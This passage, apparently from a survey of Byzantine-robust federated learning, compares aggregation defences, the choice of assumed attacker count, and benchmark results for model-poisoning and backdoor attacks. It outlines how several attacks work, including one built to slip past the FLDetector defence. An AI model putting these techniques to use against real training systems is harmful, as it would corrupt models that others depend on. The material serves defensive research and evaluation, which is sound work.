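|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.8 | 199.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 125.9 | 124.9 | 1.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With f = 1, the server drops only one of the two hostile values, and the other gets an eighth of the weight in the average. With f = 2, it drops both. But if nobody is hostile, the server with f = 2 drops both unusual workers, and the output is the same as it would have been without them.

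Trimming too little can be much worse than trimming too much. If the hostile workers sent a million instead of 1,000, the error would be about a thousand times larger. Trimming too much cannot push the output outside the range of the honest values, so the error here cannot exceed 5.

Two hostile workers could also report 6, and the server would then receive the same ten numbers as if both were honest. Setting f to 2 would give the right answer if they were hostile and be wrong by 1 if they were honest, while setting f to 0 would do the reverse.

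### How the error depends on both numbers

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analysed every combination of f and h below n/2 in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. If f is too low, the error may be unbounded. They prove that a rule with a guarantee against f hostile workers may have none against f + 1, using the trimmed mean as an example. Training can then diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size. This does not apply to every rule. The median, for example, has no f to set and withstands any minority of hostile workers.

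If f is at least h, the rule keeps its guarantee, but its robustness coefficient κ cannot be lower than

f/(n − f − h).

When f equals h, this formula reduces to the lower bound f/(n − 2f) from the earlier discussion of the one-half limit. The example there, in which 75 workers report 0 and 25 report 1, also shows where the new formula comes from. A rule that withstands 25 hostile workers must output exactly 0. But if all the workers are honest, the true average is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875, so the squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, which matches 25/75.

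The table gives the floor on κ for 100 workers.

| Assumed f | None hostile | 10 hostile | 25 hostile | 40 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.125 | May be infinite | May be infinite |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.5 | May be infinite |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 2 |

If 10 workers are hostile, a server set to tolerate 40 has an error floor more than six times as high as one set to tolerate 10.

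The same fraction, multiplied by the heterogeneity bound G², limits how close training can get to an optimum. In the example that Chen, Zhang and Huang use to prove this, even the Byzantine workers train honestly. With 16 workers, no attackers and f = 4, four workers would have losses that are lowest at −1, and the other twelve at 0. The best model for all 16 is at −0.25. The server has to follow the twelve that agree, so if training converges, it converges to 0.

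They also prove that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of these lower bounds. The constant is 84 for κ, and the training bound multiplies that by another 90. The theory therefore shows how the error grows with f but gives little indication of how much accuracy a server would lose.

### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had already proved that when there are no attackers, a rule's worst-case error grows with the number of Byzantine workers it can tolerate. They also derived tight lower bounds on the convergence of gradient descent with such rules for the same case.

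In the form that Chen, Zhang and Huang cite, the coefficient without attackers is at least f/(n − f), and the trimmed mean attains this bound. The example in which two honest workers report 6 is an instance of this worst case. With f = 2, the squared error is 1 and the variance is 4, so their ratio is 1/4, which equals f/(n − f) = 2/8.

A rule without an f to set can be just as inaccurate. For 16 workers, the median's coefficient is 7/9, the same as that of a trimmed mean with f at its maximum of 7. The geometric median's coefficient is 1, so its error can be as large as the honest workers' standard deviation.

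Chen, Zhang and Huang measured the effect on accuracy by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. Either none or four of the workers were hostile, and the hostile ones sent random vectors. The table gives the accuracy for the most and least heterogeneous data they tried.

| Assumed f | None hostile, very different data | None hostile, similar data | Four hostile, very different data | Four hostile, similar data |
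|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Allowing for seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with similar data and 22.2 points with very different data. Allowing for three when there were four ruined the model, even though a hostile number should have survived the trimming for only about one parameter in eight. One could survive only if all four fell on the same side of the honest values, and each was about as likely to be above those values as below them.

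When workers held very different data and f = 4, the model did better with four hostile workers than with none. This is probably because the server drops eight values per parameter in both cases. When four attackers sent extreme numbers, about half of the dropped values were theirs, so the server kept eight of the 12 honest values, compared with eight of 16 when there were no attackers.

Random vectors are easy to trim, so these results may overstate the benefit of a high f. The Little Is Enough attack uses values within the range of the honest ones, so trimming more values from each end does not reliably remove them.

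Chen, Zhang and Huang advise never setting f below the true number of attackers and keeping any excess as small as possible. This is sensible, but they offer no way to find the true number. A server that samples workers cannot follow the advice closely, because it has to allow for rounds that happen to include unusually many attackers. In Allouah and colleagues' example, the server samples 26 workers and sets f to 11, though a typical round would include about three attackers. The floor on κ in such a round is 0.92, compared with 0.15 if the server could safely set f to 3.

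### Honest workers who look like attackers

When the server allowed for 25 attackers among 100 workers, the 25 honest workers who reported 1 had no influence on the output. Every rule with a finite κ has this effect, because it must ignore any f workers whenever all the others agree exactly. Real updates never agree exactly, so an unusual worker would normally lose only part of its influence.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured this loss of influence with real medical data on heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer in six regions and skin lesions at six centres. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping all gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data, this was the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 of the 486 training records. In the other two datasets, however, larger institutions tended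 to lose influence.

Weighting hospitals in proportion to their data creates a different problem. One centre held 53.4% of the skin images. Under a weighted median, a centre with more than half the weight determines the output alone, so this one would control the model, and the defence would fail if it turned hostile.

Small consortia also have little choice of f. With four hospitals, even f = 1 allows for a quarter of them to be hostile. The trimmed mean then drops half the values for every parameter and becomes identical to the median, and Malkani rules out Krum and Bulyan because they need more workers. With f = 2, none of the robust rules is valid.

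To separate the damage done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data, Malkani also trained models with one hospital left out. Leaving out the largest hospital lowered results by 15.0 to 19.1 points on the heart data and 7.5 to 10.4 points on the skin images. When that hospital attacked instead, rules that ignore the size of each dataset lost only 2.3 to 3.8 points more on the skin images, and the heart results changed by less than three points. These tests also indicate the loss from excluding a large hospital by mistake, since the other hospitals would lose its data whether it was hostile or honest.

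Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) proposed a partial remedy in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The server puts workers into random groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages, so an unusual worker stands out less. However, Malkani notes that the method needs more than 2f groups of at least two workers each, which is impossible with four hospitals.

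The problem is worse when a training method gives more influence to workers for whom the model does badly. In one such method, each worker multiplies its update by its loss. If two workers' unscaled updates have the same length, a worker with a loss of 2 sends an update four times as long as a worker with a loss of 0.5. A filter based on update length cannot distinguish this scaling from an attack.

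*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether each update could be a mixture of the updates that trusted examples of each class would produce. The server needs 20 labelled examples per class. In tests on four datasets, the method rejected at most 9.7% of updates from honest workers with high losses. But the server must still specify f, which equalled the true number of attackers in the tests.

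### Methods that try to avoid choosing f

Norm bounding uses a limit on the length of updates instead of f, the assumed number of attackers, and Bant uses trusted data. Other methods adjust the defence during training.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let the server learn how much weight to give each worker. Their method, FedLAW, has four steps per round:

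1. Workers send their gradients, and the server makes a trial update of the model using the current weights.
2. Workers report their loss and gradient for the trial model.
3. The server raises the weights of workers whose gradients agree with the combined direction and lowers those of workers with high losses.
4. It keeps only the s largest weights, sets the rest to zero, and adjusts the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 and none exceeds a cap t.

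The researchers tested FedLAW with 200 workers, of whom 10% to 40% were hostile. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of workers flipping labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy, and the next-best method, Bulyan, reached 62.2%. That lead is less impressive than it looks, because 80 workers were hostile and Bulyan's guarantee covers at most 49 out of 200. With more heterogeneous data and 40% of workers reversing their gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4%, about three points above the next-best method. Against the Little Is Enough attack, it roughly matched the strongest alternatives.

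FedLAW does not entirely avoid the choice of f, because someone must still set s. If s is n − f and the cap is 1/(n − f), the server has to exclude exactly f workers and weight the others equally, as a conventional filter would. A higher cap gives the server more freedom. With ten workers, s = 8 and a cap of 0.2, it could spread the weight over five to eight workers.

The guarantee also requires an honest majority, limited differences among honest workers, and hostile updates no longer than the longest honest one. The server can enforce the last condition by shortening updates that are too long. Lowering the weights of workers with high losses may penalise honest workers whose data are hard to learn from. Parsa and colleagues argue that learned weights represent honest workers more fairly than equal weights do, but they report average accuracy, which would not reveal harm to a small group.

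A server can also switch between aggregation rules during training. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a defence that adaptively chooses among several existing ones, aiming to perform well on average without being vulnerable in the worst case. The researchers report that the server stays robust even when a substantial share of updates is poisoned. Such a method works only if at least one of the available rules is effective against the current attack and the server can tell which one.

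The same researchers warn against treating existing defences as secure. Their new attack, Trapsetter, reduced accuracy by a further 8 to 10% compared with the best earlier attacks.

### When lost accuracy is like an insurance premium

Researchers who favour worst-case defences can reply that a small, certain loss of accuracy is worth accepting to prevent a large, uncertain one. Sun and colleagues, for instance, call their method's lower accuracy without an attack "the price of a substantially higher adversarial floor". When nobody attacked, the method was 1.2 to 2.6 points less accurate than the best alternative on three of their four datasets. Under the most damaging of seven attacks, it was 3.9 to 30.1 points more accurate than the strongest alternative, depending on the dataset.

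Whether to accept lower accuracy in exchange for protection depends on how likely an attack is. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 16 workers holding similar data, setting f to 4 instead of 0 lowered accuracy by 2.3 points without an attack and raised it by 65.8 points when four workers attacked. It therefore raises expected accuracy if the chance of such an attack is above about 3%. When the workers held very different data, the loss was 17.1 points and the gain was 44.6, so the threshold is about 28%.

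These thresholds assume that the provider cannot recover from an attack. A provider that sees accuracy fall to 10% can start again with a higher f and lose only the time and computing power already used. Protection is more valuable against damage the provider would not notice, but robust rules are least reliable against the subtle attacks that cause such damage.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi suggest that a provider who expects few attackers could allow for only 5% to 10% of workers being attackers, which gives some robustness with almost no effect on convergence. They propose choosing the percentage based on how expensive an attack should be. In a system of a million phones at $25 each, allowing for 5% would force an attacker to spend more than $1.25 million on devices, though only about $50,000 if fake workers cost a dollar each. They also recommend that anyone who claims their system is robust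 state the percentage they chose.

The comparison fails if the robust rule does not protect against the attack that occurs. A bound on overall error gives little protection against backdoors, and Peng and colleagues found robust rules too conservative for label poisoning. Robust rules also affect participants unequally. A hospital with unusual patients may lose much of its influence on the model, while hospitals whose patients resemble one another keep theirs and receive most of the protection.

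## How the assumed attacker changes which defences look good

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, tested the trimmed mean in two experiments with the same images and the same share of hostile workers. They changed only how they divided the images among the workers and which attack the hostile workers used. The trimmed mean lost five percentage points of accuracy in one experiment and 35 in the other, so a reader could reasonably call it a good defence or a useless one, depending on which result they saw.

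### The trimmed mean against different attackers

The images were from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Of the 100 workers, 20 were hostile, and these knew the server's rule and saw every honest update.

Khan and colleagues divided the images in two ways. In the grouped split, workers belong to ten groups, and each group gets extra images of one class. In the Dirichlet split, a random draw sets each worker's mix of classes, so workers differ in the number and kind of images they hold. The table shows accuracy with and without the Fang attack, which pushes each parameter in the wrong direction as far as the rule allows.

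| How the images were divided | No attack | Fang attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped, almost evenly | 89% | 84% |
| Grouped, very unevenly | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, moderately unevenly | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, very unevenly | 86% | 59% |

Uneven data caused a loss of at most five points when nobody attacked, but the loss caused by the attack grew from five points in the top row to 27 in the bottom row. A stronger attack, which searches each round for the largest harmful update the rule will accept, lowered the bottom row to 51%. In the grouped split, workers in the same group have nearly identical data, so honest updates cluster together. Honest updates are more scattered in the Dirichlet split, which can make a harmful one hard to distinguish from them.

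The hostile share matters at least as much. On FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues made 60 of 300 workers hostile, and accuracy under the trimmed mean fell from 82% to 66%. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, an earlier paper, the trimmed mean lost no more than about one point on the same dataset when at most 0.1% of workers were hostile. Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr worked on both papers. Khan and colleagues use 20% hostile workers by default to stay comparable with earlier research, but that is 2,000 times the 0.01% that *Back to the Drawing Board* treats as practical for model poisoning. The 16-point loss therefore describes what happens if an attacker controls a fifth of the workers, which a provider with millions of phones may have little reason to expect.

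### What fifty papers tested

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers from leading venues on defences and found six common weaknesses in how researchers test them. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each weakness on the results.

| Weakness | How common | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets on which attacks do little damage | About 30% relied on MNIST | Defence looks stronger |
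| Workers with similar data | About 50% | Defence looks stronger |
| Slow training algorithm | About 40% | Attack looks stronger |
| No test at cross-device scale | 76% | Attack looks stronger, and running costs stay hidden |
| Only simple attacks | About 40% | Defence looks stronger |
| No results for individual workers | 96% | Harm to some workers stays hidden |

Khan and colleagues say in their abstract that the 30% used only MNIST, but their main text does not make clear whether some of these papers also used other datasets.

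The slow algorithm is FedSGD, in which each worker computes one gradient per round. In federated averaging, workers take many training steps between rounds, so the model needs fewer rounds, which gives attackers fewer chances to interfere. An earlier test on MNIST ran FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and the Fang attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging and the trimmed mean, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96%. Part of the damage in the earlier test was therefore due to the training algorithm, and either changing the algorithm or using a better defence could have prevented it.

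The researchers also re-tested FLDetector, a more elaborate defence. It predicts each worker's next update from its previous one and from recent changes in the model, then removes workers whose updates are far from the prediction. It classified every worker correctly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even after the researchers added small errors to the data. On FEMNIST, where honest workers differ more, it missed every hostile worker.

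Khan and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for FLDetector. Each hostile worker computes the same prediction as the server and adds to it a harmful change about as large as the usual gap between predicted and actual updates. They tested the attack on four datasets with two training algorithms and four proportions of hostile workers, from 5% to 20%. FLDetector missed at least some hostile workers in 30 of the 32 combinations, and missed every hostile worker in 20.

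The defence also removed honest workers by mistake. On MNIST with FedSGD and 20 hostile workers out of 100, it missed all 20 and flagged 45% of the honest ones. Removing the flagged workers would raise the hostile share from 20% to 31%, since 20 hostile and 44 honest workers would remain.

FedRecover is meant to repair a model after an attack. The server saves every update during training. Once it has identified the hostile workers, it repeats the training without them. It estimates most of the honest workers' updates and occasionally requests real ones. On MNIST, an attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover restored it to 91%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were still 11 and 19 points less accurate than models trained without an attack.

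Those figures assume that the server knows exactly which workers were hostile. When Khan and colleagues assumed that the server missed 30% of the hostile workers and wrongly excluded 30% of the honest ones, the repaired FEMNIST model reached 67%, barely better than the attacked model's 66%. In another comparison, FedRecover reached about 76%, while retraining from scratch with honest workers reached about 80% with the same amount of communication, and neither result would have shown up in a test on MNIST with perfect detection.

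### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

Researchers usually test a new defence with their own code, threat model and measure of success. *ByzFL* (2025) argues that these differences make it hard to compare methods fairly, and offers a software library for such tests as one response. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions. With two datasets, two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity, they tested 2,040 combinations.

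Eight of the attacks alter updates to lower overall accuracy. The other seven, which the researchers group as data poisoning, try to cause particular wrong answers, mostly through backdoors. Some of these seven alter updates too. The table shows mean results for plain averaging and nine of the defences. A good defence has high accuracy in the middle columns and a low attack success rate in the last two.

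| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Success of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
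| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops the updates farthest out along it. FLAME groups updates by direction to remove outliers, shortens long updates to the median length and adds noise.

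The ranking depends heavily on the attacker's goal. FLTrust, whose server has trusted data, was the best defence against model poisoning on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10, targeted attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time against FLTrust and only 8.6% of the time against Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning on MNIST. Norm bounding ranked third against model poisoning on MNIST but gave almost no protection against targeted attacks. The trimmed mean did slightly worse against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 than using no defence.

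FLTrust failed against four hostile workers out of ten in the test by Shestakov and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues gave the server data from the same distribution as the workers' data, and FLTrust held up even when almost half the workers were hostile. The share of hostile workers therefore does not explain the different results, but the set-up of Shestakov and colleagues' test may.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of hostile workers on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50. Under model poisoning, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35% and FLAME's by about 20%, while DnC and FLTrust lost only about 1%. Under data poisoning, FLAME held up best, and DnC and FLTrust deteriorated most. Based on these results, a provider that expected many saboteurs would choose a different defence from one that expected many backdoor attackers.

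Heterogeneity changed the results even more, but not in every setting. When workers trained on MNIST with FedSGD, unevenly distributed classes reduced the median's accuracy under model poisoning from 91.9% to 52.3% and FLAME's from 94.4% to 55.0%. FLTrust's fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Without an attack, average accuracy across the defences fell by three points, so most of the loss came from the attacks. On CIFAR-10, with several training steps per round, the same unevenness lowered the median's accuracy by less than one point and DnC's by about one.

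### Averages over attacks

Averaging a defence's accuracy over a list of attacks treats each attack as equally likely, so the result is an average-case measure even when every attack on the list comes from worst-case research. A defence that keeps 75% accuracy against seven attacks but only 10% against the eighth averages about 67%. A defence that keeps 65% against all eight has a lower average, but an attacker who can choose among the attacks would do much less damage to it.

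The same problem affects the scores for plain averaging, which reached average accuracies of 57% and 62% only because many of the attacks on the list do not send the enormous updates that ruin an average. Krum scored below plain averaging on MNIST, but this does not show that averaging is safer against an attacker who knows which rule the server uses.

It is also hard to tell in advance which attacks are weak. Khan and colleagues count random noise and sign flipping among the simple attacks that make a defence look better than it is. But in the benchmark, these two and the Fang attack did the most damage on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy across the defences was 50% to 54% under these three attacks, compared with 71% under no attack. The Little Is Enough attack, which broke several defences in 2019, lowered accuracy only to 70%.

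The two findings are compatible because large random updates defeat defences that filter poorly, several of which are in the benchmark, but have little effect on a rule such as the median. Noise is therefore a weak test of a new rule similar to the median.

Tuning explains much of the poor result for Little Is Enough. Zhang and colleagues set the size of the shift with the original paper's formula, which depends only on the numbers of workers and attackers. For ten attackers among 50 workers, the formula gives about 0.25 standard deviations, whereas Baruch and colleagues used a full standard deviation in their CIFAR-10 test. The attack can therefore be a weak test at its default setting, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs manual tuning to be effective.

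### Backdoors under practical constraints

Chen, Zhao and colleagues designed the TFLlib experiments around the opposite concern, that researchers give attackers too much help. They made 1% to 10% of the 100 workers hostile and selected ten workers per round, so a round included 0.1 to one hostile worker on average. The six datasets covered photographs, handwriting, news articles, film reviews, shopping records and hospital records.

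In the practical setting, workers held different mixes of classes, slower devices did less training, and workers with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates. The ideal setting had none of these differences, except that FEMNIST kept its natural division by writer. The researchers averaged the success rate over the last tenth of the rounds and also measured how much it fluctuated.

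In the ideal setting, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results varied much more:

- On the hospital records, a backdoor based on rare, unusual inputs remained effective at every hostile share. The other three attacks tested there did much worse.
- On the shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several workers reached a high success rate at one hostile share. Accuracy on normal data collapsed at the same point, so a provider would probably have noticed.
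- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still succeeded most of the time.

Adding hostile workers did not always make an attack stronger. Some attacks with high average success also varied widely from round to round, so reporting only the final round could have made them look either reliable or harmless.

The server used plain averaging throughout, so these results do not show whether any robust rule would have stopped the backdoors that survived, or whether one would have been worth its drawbacks. The results also cover only backdoors. TFLlib includes untargeted attacks, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues did not publish results for them.

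The restrictions on the attacker matter too. Chen, Zhao and colleagues rule out magnified updates because these visibly damage the model, but plain averaging does not block them, and an attacker who does not mind being noticed could send them. Model replacement, one of the tested attacks, normally magnifies its update until it dominates the average, so its weak results on the shopping and hospital records are not surprising.

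### Whether heterogeneity helps the attacker

Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks partly to random selection and partly to heterogeneity. The two settings, as they define them, differ only in heterogeneity, so it probably accounts for most of the difference in attack strength. Yet *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, concludes that heterogeneity gives attackers "larger leeway" for model poisoning.

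Both can be right because the workshop paper tests robust defences, which judge each update by how far it is from the others. Suppose honest workers' values for one parameter average 1, and the server accepts anything within 1.5 standard deviations of that average. If the standard deviation is 0.1, hostile workers can report values as low as 0.85, and if a fifth of the workers do so, the overall average falls to 0.97. If the standard deviation is 1, they can report −0.5, and the average falls to 0.7. The greater spread among honest workers lets the same number of attackers move the average ten times as far.

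Plain averaging has no filter to evade, so this extra cover does not help the attacker. The attacker still faces the drawbacks of a heterogeneous system. Hostile devices can be slow or lose their connections too, and honest updates that point in many directions may disrupt a backdoor that needs many rounds to take hold.

The attacker must also adjust to the greater spread to benefit from it. In the example, hostile workers who kept reporting 0.85 would do no more damage than before. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that Little Is Enough and another attack designed for workers with similar data became much more effective when recalibrated for workers with different data. They often did more damage than newer attacks designed for heterogeneous systems. This fits the weak results of Little Is Enough in the 2,040-setting benchmark, where a formula that ignores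 heterogeneity set the attack's strength.

Heterogeneity therefore tends to make robust rules less reliable against a well-tuned attacker, though it can also cause untuned backdoors to fail more often when the server has no defence. A provider cannot use those failures to dismiss the risk to robust rules, because adopting such a rule would give attackers a reason to exploit the heterogeneity.

### Errors in opposite directions

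A weak test attack makes a defence look strong. FLDetector seemed perfect on MNIST until Khan and colleagues designed an attack against it. An implausibly strong attacker instead makes a simple defence look useless. If researchers give the attacker 20% of the workers in every experiment, they may never fairly test a simple method that would cope with 0.1%.

Correcting one error can introduce the other, as another experiment by Khan and colleagues shows. They trained a language model on posts by about 342,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, selecting 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds. The server used plain averaging, with no robust rule. The Fang attack did serious damage when 20% of users were hostile, but the researchers note that such an attacker would need more than 60,000 devices, which they consider impractical. The attack had no effect when fewer than 5% were hostile,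 although they give the threshold as 2% elsewhere in the paper. They conclude that plain averaging is robust at large scale.

The lower share is more realistic, but the conclusion is too strong. If 2% of users are hostile, a sample of 50 includes one on average, and one is enough to ruin a plain average. The attack must have been harmless because its updates were modest in size. The Fang attack is designed to get past a robust rule, so it is a poor test of a server that accepts every update. The server also applied the average through Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's change by the size of recent updates, which may have limited the damage further.

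A test with 20% hostile users exaggerates the danger to a large provider, while a test with 2% may underestimate it. A fair test would combine the small share with the most damaging attack that so few users could carry out against that particular server. Shejwalkar and colleagues took this approach in 2021, testing plain averaging against a few hostile users who sent enormous updates.

### What a paper should report

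A reader can judge a claim of robustness only if the paper specifies the attacker and the test in enough detail. Six items matter most:

- **Hostile share, in total and per round.** "10% hostile" could mean one attacker in every sample of ten, or a random number that is often zero and occasionally four. The paper should also state what number the server assumed.
- **Access.** The paper should state whether hostile workers can change only labels, all their data or the updates themselves, and any limit on the length of their updates.
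- **Knowledge.** The attacker may know the aggregation rule, the current model, the honest updates or the server's trusted data, and each of these can change the result.
- **Adaptation to the defence.** At least one attack should target the defence being proposed, with its strength tuned for the dataset at hand.
- **Heterogeneity.** The method of dividing the data matters as well as the degree of unevenness, as the Fashion-MNIST results show. Accuracy without an attack, under the same division, is needed for comparison.
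- **Which accuracy.** The best round, the final round and the worst round can give very different figures, and so can an average over the last rounds.

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every worker's update, and that most workers are honest. In their method, the server finds the submitted update farthest from the extreme values, adds several copies of it to the others and then applies the median or trimmed mean. The copies make the set of updates more uniform, which reduces the influence of outliers.

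Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the copies. But the server chooses which update to copy using a fixed formula and information the attacker already has, so the attacker could work out the choice. A hostile worker might even design its update so that the server chooses it. A convincing test of this defence would include an attacker who tries that.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead when some classes or workers count for less in it than others. Khan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, and the Fang attack reduced its accuracy from 71% to 43%. They then removed 90% of the images from nine of the ten classes and repeated the test. Overall accuracy under attack was 48%, which makes the defence look better, but most of that accuracy came from the one large class, where the model was still right 64% of the time. Average accuracy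 across the ten classes fell from 52% to 27%.
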